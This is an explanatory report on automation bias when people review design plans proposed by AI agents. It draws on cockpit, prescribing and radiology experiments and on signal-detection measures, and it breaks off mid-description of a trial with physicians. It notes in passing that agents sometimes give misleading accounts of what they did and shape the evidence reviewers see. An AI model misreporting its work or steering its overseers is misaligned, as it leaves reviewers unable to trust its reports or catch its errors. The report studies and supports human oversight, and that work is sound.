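# Automation bias in the review of design decisions proposed by AI agents

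## What is automation bias, and what is an advisory AI agent?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's output over other evidence, so that people follow the aid's errors or miss what it leaves out. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits, where computers took over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection while pilots stayed responsible for the flight. Researchers have since looked for the same tendency in medicine and, more recently, in work with AI systems that write text and code. The newest of these systems, AI agents, do more than give a warning or a single answer. They take a goal, work through many steps, and produce a design, a plan or an analysis, which a person then has to check. The question here is whether the agent's advice makes that person worse at catching errors.

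### Errors of omission and commission

In early cockpit research, the psychologists Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of glass cockpits (cockpits with electronic displays) fly test scenarios. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot might read the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

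An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation despite available contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka describes a simplified flight task in which students could make both errors. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. A panel in one corner of the screen announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Students made an omission error if they did nothing when a gauge entered its red zone and the panel stayed blank. They made a commission error if they obeyed an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Skitka had told them that the panel could be wrong but the gauges never were, so they had no good reason to obey the panel when the two disagreed.

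Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both a person who follows the panel without checking the gauges and a person who checks them, sees the contradiction and follows the panel anyway. The two mistakes look the same to an observer, but they probably need different remedies.

Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Writers often use it interchangeably with automation bias. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, as the joystick competed with the gauges in Skitka's experiment. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, and the review tried to explain them together. The distinction is still useful because complacency concerns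 how much someone checks, and a pilot can be complacent for years without making an error if the equipment works. Light checking doesn't prove complacency either. It makes sense to check a reliable aid less often than an unreliable one, so judging someone complacent requires some idea of how much checking would have been enough.

### An agent that advises

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An advisory agent has a narrower role. It does multi-step work and proposes a decision, which a person, called the reviewer, then accepts, changes or rejects.

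Suppose a company wants a small web service for its staff to book meeting rooms. An engineer gives an agent the written brief, the code of the old booking system and a budget, and asks for a plan. The agent splits the job into parts, reads the old code, looks up hosting prices, runs a trial with simulated visitors and drops an option that does badly in the trial. Some hours later, it produces a document with its proposals. For the data store, it proposes a relational database, which would keep the bookings in linked tables. It also proposes a caching scheme, in which the service keeps a copy of the room list for five minutes so that it doesn't have to query the database at every visit, and a six-week schedule. The engineer must approve the plan before anyone starts building.

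Suppose the plan has two faults. The first is a five-minute cache, which breaks the brief's requirement that a cancelled room show as free within ten seconds. An engineer who has the brief open but approves the cache because the agent recommended it makes a commission error. The second is that the schedule leaves no time for moving existing bookings out of the old system, a risk missing from the agent's list. An engineer who approves the plan because every listed risk has been dealt with makes an omission error. Only skimming the plan because another service had just gone down would look like complacency, even if the plan were sound.

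The choice of data store is harder to judge. A document database, which keeps each booking as a self-contained record, might have worked just as well, so an engineer who accepts the agent's choice has not obviously missed anything. Many design decisions are like this, so it is harder to say what counts as an error in design work than it was in the cockpit.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), describes how the reviewer's job has changed with the technology. Older AI systems typically gave one output, such as a risk score, and the user judged whether it was correct. Systems that generate text or code give open-ended outputs, often with no single correct answer to check them against. Agents also produce a long series of intermediate steps, faster than anyone can read them, and sometimes give a misleading account of what they did. The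 user also has two roles, as the person who wants the result and the person who must guard against a bad one.

Another difference may be the largest one for the booking service. The gauges in Skitka's experiment were independent of the panel, so a student who doubted the panel could check it by glancing at them. The engineer would get much of the evidence for judging the agent's plan from the agent itself, which chose which trial to run, which prices to look up and which rejected option to mention in the document. The brief and the old code are also available, but someone has to make the effort to read them.

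### Informing, recommending, acting

A machine can supply information, recommend a decision, or act. A dashboard that shows how many people open the booking page each minute supplies information. An agent that proposes a relational database recommends a decision. An agent that creates the database and moves the bookings into it acts, and the person responsible finds out afterwards. In this report, only an agent that recommends is advisory, because a person decides whether to carry out its proposal.

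Real systems seldom keep to one role. Skitka's panel both announced events and displayed the response to make. The booking agent recommends a plan, but it also acted on a small scale when it ran the trial, and it supplies information whenever it reports a result. The line between recommending and acting is even less firm. Many agents pause to ask for permission, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that follows when users answer one request after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent that asks before every command is formally only recommending, but if the engineer clicks "yes" without reading, it is effectively acting on its own. Some of the evidence for this fatigue comes from people's own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, which make the effect believable but don't measure how many errors get through.

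### Day-long tasks and short reviews

The question has become pressing because the pieces of work given to AI agents have grown. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by a "50% time horizon", which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that the horizon had risen from about five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, because the test set contains few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even 5.3 hours is most of a working day, though, and stronger models have come out since. Developers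 also encourage people to delegate more. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of one of these newer models, OpenAI tells customers that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

A reviewer who repeated twelve hours of work to check it would lose all the time the agent had saved. So the reviewer can check only part of the work and has to decide which part, often using the agent's own summary as a guide.

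Reviewers also still have plenty of errors to find. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and it found models weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. Like planning the booking service, this is design work with goals and constraints but no set of correct answers to check against. METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index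 of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

METR's staff rejected the bad designs, so expert reviewers can reject an AI system's work when they set out to score it. A mostly sound plan with one error is harder to judge, and such plans are likely to become the usual case as models improve. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act already makes human oversight a main safeguard and expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias.

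### The official summary of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official statement on automation bias. Over 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the report, Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They report that in aviation and monitoring tasks it has led people to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. For AI, they cite studies of assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and a writing experiment in which a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions participants expressed in their texts and the opinions they held.

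They conclude that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI "has accumulated" since January 2025, and that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. They give no general figure for how many errors people miss, and they rely on work published before December 2025, which predates the long-running agents described above. The same chapter reports that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after some months of using it. This is a loss of skill rather than automation bias, which occurs while people are using the aid.

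Bengio and colleagues feature one experiment most prominently, from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly read from it, but that the researchers had actually written. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. According to the official summary, people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI.

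Both statements are accurate, but the one about effort is incomplete. Beck and colleagues asked half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject figures without making them worse at telling good figures from bad, and a study has to measure these two effects separately. The researchers measured participants' attitudes but could not assign them, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they caught more wrong figures.

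A more basic limit of the experiment is that every participant saw a suggested figure. Beck and colleagues could compare different ways of reviewing AI output, but they had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so the results cannot show whether the suggestions made people miss more errors than they would have missed anyway.

### Lower than what?

The claim that an advisory agent lowers error detection needs a baseline, and the booking service example has three possible ones. The engineer could work without the agent, using the brief and the old code. The engineer could review the identical plan while believing that a colleague wrote it. Or the engineer could receive the agent's trial results and list of options without its recommendation. A reviewer might do worse with the agent than under one baseline but no worse than under another, so a study's result for one comparison may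 not hold for the other two.

Skitka gave half of the students the panel and the other half only the instruments, then counted how many in each group missed the same six events, on which the panel stayed blank. She reasoned that people overlook things even without automation, so only the misses beyond that level can be attributed to the aid. This method works for omission errors but not, as she noted, for commission errors, because a student without a panel has no wrong instruction to follow. Similarly, an engineer working alone has no agent's cache to approve without scrutiny, though the engineer may come up with a five-minute cache unaided.

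## How can one tell whether advice lowers error detection?

To show that advice lowers error detection, researchers need at least two groups of reviewers who judge the same material, one with the advice and one without it. They should assign reviewers to the groups at random, because people who choose to use an agent may differ from the rest in skill or patience. They must know which items are flawed, and they must also include sound ones, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every flaw without distinguishing flawed items from sound ones.

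A control group without advice is hard to create when studying an advisory agent. In Skitka's experiment, participants had the gauges with or without the panel. The agent's plan for the booking service, however, is both the advice and the thing to check, so removing the advice leaves reviewers with nothing to check. Researchers can instead ask questions that people can answer with or without the agent, such as whether a five-minute cache meets the brief. They can also keep the plan and change what reviewers know about it, or keep the evidence and remove the recommendation.

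### What each comparison isolates

Comparing engineers who have the agent with engineers who work alone measures the whole effect of introducing the agent. That is useful to a manager deciding whether to adopt it, but it doesn't show what causes the effect. Besides the agent's advice, the engineers who have it also get its trial results, its list of options and a finished document, and any of these could be the reason if they miss more errors. The two groups may also spend different amounts of time on the work. In real planning they even do different jobs, since the engineers working alone write a plan and those with the agent check one. For example, an engineer who has spent two days in the old code to write a plan knows that it holds bookings that somebody will have to move.

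If both groups review the same plan but one is told that a colleague wrote it, the comparison isolates the effect of believing that a machine wrote it. However, it cannot reveal any harm that the two groups share. If a confident recommendation from anyone makes reviewers careless, both groups will miss the same number of errors. The colleague label can also affect the result in other ways, because reviewers may picture a senior colleague or a new recruit, and they may hesitate to offend a person.

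The closest test of the recommendation's own effect is to give both groups the agent's trial results, prices and options, and tell only one group that the agent recommends the relational database. However, the agent still gathered the evidence. If it ran only trials that suit a relational database, reviewers can guess what it would recommend, and the evidence given to both groups will omit any risk that it overlooked. A study could then find that the recommendation does no harm even though the choice of evidence does. Reviewers without a recommendation may also read for longer because they have to reach a conclusion themselves. A recommendation may do harm by shortening this reading, so it helps to record how long reviewers take.

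### Misses that would have happened anyway

To tell whether advice lowers error detection, a study must compare the errors missed by people who had advice with those missed by people who did not. Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions tables had no unadvised group. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, many of them about AI behaviour, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone and others had help from an AI model. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the group's answer.

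One form of help showed people three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short reason. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested by itself, people with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. Most of the errors made with help would probably have happened anyway, because questions that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too, but the help might explain the difference of 16 percentage points. A second form of help, in which the model Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them, was associated with a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

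Even these differences may not be caused by the help. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot confirm from their records that participants were randomly assigned to them, so they call the comparisons observational.

The researchers also found and repaired two mistakes in their baseline. On one set of questions, the unassisted group at first had about seven answers per question and the assisted groups about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so this made working alone look better than it was. On another set, the software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their formatting but almost none of the Gemini-assisted answers. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions.

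Some researchers compare each person's judgments before and after seeing the advice. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 experts score 12 teaching videos, then showed them an AI system's scores and reasons and let them revise. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. However, no group revised its scores without the AI, so the experts might have improved just by going over the scores a second time. Dong and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association, not a causal effect. The same caution would apply if the scores had become worse.

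### Sensitivity and criterion

A fall in errors caught can mean that reviewers have become less able to spot errors or less ready to report them. Telling these apart requires both the catch rate, which is the share of flawed proposals that the reviewer identifies as flawed, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer identifies as flawed. Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate the ability to spot errors from the readiness to report them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using this theory to study human oversight of AI.

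Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each plan looks. The impressions of sound plans form a bell curve, and those of flawed plans form another, further towards "wrong". The curves overlap because some sound plans look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard account, in which the unit is the standard deviation and a d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the curves. A positive c means that the reviewer needs more evidence than that before objecting. The formulas are:

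d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

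A hypothetical reviewer working without advice catches 70% of flawed plans and rejects 20% of sound ones. Since z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842, d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37, and c is −½ (0.524 − 0.842), or about 0.16. The table compares these values with two invented results for the same reviewer with advice.

| | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadvised | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
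| Advised, case A | 50% | 8% | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| Advised, case B | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Advice reduces the number of flawed plans the reviewer catches by the same amount in both cases. In case A, the reviewer also rejects fewer sound plans and d′ hardly changes, so the reviewer tells flawed plans from sound ones about as well as before but objects less readily. In case B, the reviewer rejects as many sound plans as before, and d′ drops by more than a third.

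The criterion also rises in case B because it is measured from the halfway point between the two curves, which moves when the curves come closer together. The threshold itself is still 0.84 standard deviations above the middle of the curve for sound plans, so the rise does not indicate growing reluctance to object.

The two cases call for different remedies. In case A, a manager could make objecting easier or more welcome, and the reviewer could return to a 70% catch rate while rejecting about 19% of sound plans, much as before. In case B, encouraging objections enough to restore the 70% catch rate would lead the reviewer to reject about 38% of sound plans. That reviewer needs a better way to tell sound plans from flawed ones, such as more time or evidence from outside the agent.

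The meaning of a positive c depends on which response a study counts, so it can differ between studies. In the table, it means a reluctance to object, but in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the same theory to people taking advice, it means a tendency to reject the advice.

Estimating both numbers also takes many trials. A reviewer who catches every flawed plan has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction that counts a perfect score as half a miss. With ten flawed plans, the rate becomes 95% and z is 1.64, while with a hundred it becomes 99.5% and z is 2.58. A perfect score therefore gives a much higher d′ in the longer test. The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. Flaws range from obvious to nearly invisible, so the curve for flawed plans may well be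 wider, in which case a shift in the threshold alone can change d′.

### Why accuracy can hide the loss

Suppose that ten plans in a hundred are flawed. The unadvised reviewer catches seven of them and correctly accepts 72 of the 90 sound ones, for an accuracy of 79%. In case A, the advised reviewer catches only five but accepts about 83 sound ones, so accuracy rises to 88%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the advice had improved the review. If half of the plans were flawed, and the reviewer caught flawed plans and accepted sound ones at the same rates as before, the advice would lower accuracy from 75% to 71%.

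In the data from Shi and colleagues, overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. It changed little because gains on questions that the models got right roughly offset the large drops on questions that they got wrong. On one set of detailed plans for AI agents, people working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, against 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. People with help also wrongly rejected fewer safe plans. A higher criterion for calling a plan unsafe would produce both changes, though sensitivity could have changed too.

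A higher criterion can be reasonable. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, people who lean towards accepting advice do better when the AI is more accurate than they are. A sensible criterion depends on how reliable the agent is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a sound plan may waste an afternoon in argument, whereas missing the step that moves the old bookings could lose them, yet both mistakes lower measured accuracy by the same amount.

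### How often the errors turn up

Reviewers adjust to how often they expect to find something wrong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Each study compared a condition with targets in about half of the trials to one with targets in 30% or fewer, most often 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people need before they report a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity (how well they distinguish targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, making targets rarer raised the share of targets missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

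An experiment with a flaw in every second plan probably makes reviewers more willing to object than they would be at work. Using the same number of flaws with and without advice keeps the comparison fair, but reviewers who have just found several errors may still check everything, and the experiment could then miss a harm that appears only after months of sound plans. However, making flaws as rare as they are at work requires many more plans. If 2% of plans are flawed, the experiment needs 2,500 plans to include fifty flawed ones.

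The kind of seeded error (a flaw that researchers put in on purpose) also matters. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. The extra trials helped students find the same letter in the ordinary trials, but when all the extra trials contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Similarly, seeding many wrong cache times might make engineers good at checking numbers, but researchers would learn little about whether the engineers notice a step missing from the schedule.

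Reviewing a design differs from searching for a letter, and rarity could have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They also describe categorisation experiments without such feedback, in which people who saw fewer clear examples of a category began to include borderline ones. A reviewer of plans seldom gets quick feedback and has to decide what counts as a flaw, so after a long run of good plans they might stop looking or start objecting to trivial things.

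### Noticing, reporting and correcting

Researchers need separate measures of whether reviewers notice an error, report it, and correct it. An engineer may notice that the cache is too slow but say nothing because the team wants to start building. In a study that counts only objections, this looks the same as not noticing. Another engineer may report the problem but then propose a thirty-second cache, which still breaks the ten-second rule in the brief. Researchers can ask reviewers afterwards what they noticed, record their objections, and check the plan they finally approve. Asking for a correction can itself make people less willing to report an error, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

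Dong and colleagues measured two of the steps separately. They replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones, asked the experts how much they agreed with each score, and let them revise their own. The experts disagreed with 44% of the seeded wrong scores and 10% of the sound ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. The experts revised their own scores about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%), and Dong and colleagues conclude that detecting an error need not lead to a revision. However, the experts had settled on their own scores before they saw the AI's, so an expert who spotted a wrong AI score but already had a good one had nothing to correct. With the booking service, by contrast, the faulty plan goes ahead unless the engineer changes it.

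### Measures of appropriate reliance

Much recent research on AI advice is about whether people rely on it appropriately. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance (agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong) but notes that the literature has not defined the term well.

A single score for appropriate reliance, which counts both accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice, can rise even when people catch no more errors, as accuracy can. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people accepting more of the correct advice. They overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

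Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure how people respond to correct and wrong advice separately. A person answers, sees the advice and answers again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Low relative self-reliance is direct evidence that people give up correct judgements after seeing advice, although some might have changed their minds anyway.

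Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which means that people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They were reluctant to change their answers whatever the advice, though the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. With explanations, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they distinguished between the two slightly better.

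Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. People who do better with an AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, seem to rely on it too little. But if most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, by the definition they rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They measure two losses separately, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it on the wrong occasions, and both take into account how serious the mistakes are. The split resembles the one between criterion and sensitivity.

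The measures from Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree at first, because nobody can then observe whom the person is relying on. Some of the most worrying errors in design review occur in these cases. An engineer might already think a five-minute cache is fine when the agent proposes one, or both might overlook the old bookings. Without the agent's agreement, the engineer might have looked again. The measures also need a known right answer, which many design decisions lack.

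Some measures of reliance on advice require people to answer before they see the advice, and answering first may change how carefully they read it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. In 20 of them, people decided before they saw the advice, and only about five studies compared giving advice with giving none. An engineer who opens an agent's finished plan has usually not written down an answer first.

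## What did the experiments with cockpit and clinical decision aids find?

Two experiments, one in a simulated cockpit and one with electronic prescriptions, compared people who had a fallible aid with people who had none. In both, people missed many more problems when the aid failed to flag them than when they had no aid, although the aids helped a lot when they worked correctly. Several later clinical studies compare good advice with bad advice instead, which can make the harm look larger than it is.

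### Students in a simulated cockpit

In the experiment described in Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Across the flights, 100 events called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. Half of the students had a panel that announced events and gave instructions, but it stayed blank for six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the panel missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students with only the instruments missed 0.18 (3%).

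The students with the panel also obeyed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student disobeyed all six, and nearly a quarter obeyed every one. The totals in Skitka's report imply that students without the panel handled nearly all of the same six events correctly. Aviation Today gives the same three percentages in its account of the 1999 journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The discussion in the NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but this looks like a slip, since the report's own average works out at 59%.

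Students with the panel responded correctly to about 83 of the 88 events where it worked, compared with about 72 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the totals were 88.67 with the panel and 83.68 without it. The panel therefore led to about eleven more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the other 12. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable panel, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough, partly because Skitka counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event but counted only correct responses to ordinary events.

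Students with the panel had more misses, but they kept their symbol on the moving target no better than the others did and found the task just as difficult.

The students also didn't think the panel was infallible. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average, so people can rely on an aid that they underrate. Students who thought that the panel gave more wrong instructions tended to obey fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes this result as if the students who rated the panel most reliable made the fewest errors, but a negative correlation with estimated failures means that they tended to make more. It's also unclear whether doubting the panel led students to obey fewer wrong instructions, because students who checked the gauges would have found more wrong instructions to remember afterwards.

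Skitka did not count needless button presses, so the results can't show whether the panel made students less able to notice a problem or only less ready to respond to one.

### Professional pilots

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick found that professional pilots of glass cockpits also show automation bias, so it isn't confined to students with ten minutes of practice. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect on errors. After the experiment, the researchers noticed that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Because the researchers could not assign that feeling at random, it may not have caused the difference. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, or pilots who had just double-checked everything may have been more willing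 to say they felt accountable.

Aviation Today reports that in the group's trials, pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire would show on five indicators besides the computer's warning message. The computer then displayed a false fire warning, and nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

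The pilots evidently knew the rule they broke. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, which may help explain the contradiction. A pilot who wrongly recalls other signs of fire has no reason to see the shutdown as a mistake. Such false memories also make it risky to ask reviewers afterwards what evidence they considered. An engineer asked whether they had noticed the slow cache could sincerely remember comparing its time with the brief when they hadn't. A record of which documents the engineer opened would be better evidence, though it wouldn't prove that the engineer read them properly.

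Aviation Today cites a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Both groups had to decide what to do about an engine, so the gap suggests that the equipment influenced the decision. This comparison is more useful than one based on a false fire warning, which has no obvious counterpart for pilots who get no warning.

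### Alerts in electronic prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, applied the comparison with unaided participants to medicine and improved on it by measuring a baseline for both kinds of error. In their experiment, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of requested medicines included one that was unsafe for them. A clinical pharmacist judged one of the nine possible prescribing errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The students could look up every medicine in a standard Australian reference work built into the software.

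Each student handled three patients with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. A correct alert warned about the unsafe medicine. When the alerts were incorrect, the software did not warn about the unsafe medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong. They also told students to always double-check the alerts and to believe the reference work if the two disagreed.

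| | Missed the unsafe medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Incorrect alerts | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts cut the share of unsafe medicines that students missed by 41 percentage points, and incorrect ones raised it by 29. By that measure alone, the software would do more good than harm if it flagged more than about two in five unsafe medicines. The panel in Skitka's experiment had to be much more reliable than that to do more good than harm, mostly because the students in the simulated cockpit were already good at reading their gauges, while the medical students missed half of the unsafe medicines unaided. The two-in-five figure leaves out patients who went without a medicine they needed because of a false alarm. It also assumes that students would keep responding to alerts in the same way. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier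 evidence that people catch fewer of an aid's failures when it is highly accurate, so a better system could leave them less prepared for the errors that remain.

With incorrect alerts, students rejected fewer unsafe medicines and many more safe ones. A general reluctance to object can't explain this, because it would have made them reject fewer of both. They might still have judged the medicines as well as before but required less evidence to reject a flagged medicine and more to reject an unflagged one.

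Comparing only the medicines that carried no alert gives a rough check. With the alert system off, students rejected 51% of the unsafe medicines and 7% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. With the system on, they rejected 22% of the unsafe medicines it had missed and 5% of the safe ones without an alert. Lyell and colleagues report the 5% rate only for patients whose alerts were correct, but if students treated safe medicines the same way for the other patients, d′ fell to about 0.9. That resembles case B in the earlier table, in which the reviewer becomes worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones. The estimate is imprecise because the 5% represents only 18 rejections.

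Neither harder cases nor interruptions increased automation bias, though the researchers had expected both to. The simpler cases had three requested medicines and six pieces of information that could bear on the prescription, such as symptoms and test results. The complex ones had eight medicines and seventeen pieces of information. With incorrect alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine in 79% of the simple cases and 75% of the complex ones. They also missed it in 79% of cases when the software interrupted their reading about a medicine and made them calculate a dose before continuing.

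These null results are weak evidence that complexity and interruptions don't matter. Even without alerts, students missed about as many unsafe medicines in the complex cases (48%) as in the simple ones (46%), so the longer cases may not have been much harder. After an interruption, the half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped. Neither condition is much like working on a hospital ward at night or reviewing an engineering plan while another service is down.

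Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, who reviewed the research on automation bias in 2012, later ran an experiment with general practitioners that supports part of the result. According to Lyell and colleagues, the doctors chose what to prescribe, saw the computer's advice and could then change their answer, and incorrect advice led some of them to abandon correct choices. Harder cases made the doctors less accurate on their own but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. This finding is better evidence on complexity than the one from the medical students, because the cases did differ in difficulty.

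### From mammograms to language models

The best-known study of automation bias with medical AI, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found even larger effects. It examined how radiologists rated breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had supplied. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 24.8% for those with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced group.

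These drops measure the difference between correct and wrong suggestions, so they combine the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, incorrect alerts raised misses by about 70 points compared with correct alerts, but by 29 points compared with no alerts. Some of the radiologists' drop must likewise come from mammograms they would have misjudged unaided, but probably not most of it, since the least experienced readers were right only a fifth of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

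AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a similar result from another study, which also tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median catch rate ("sensitivity" in radiology) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The AI's errors therefore seem to have affected how readers searched the images as well as their final judgement.

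A language model can give a doctor an argument as well as a rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

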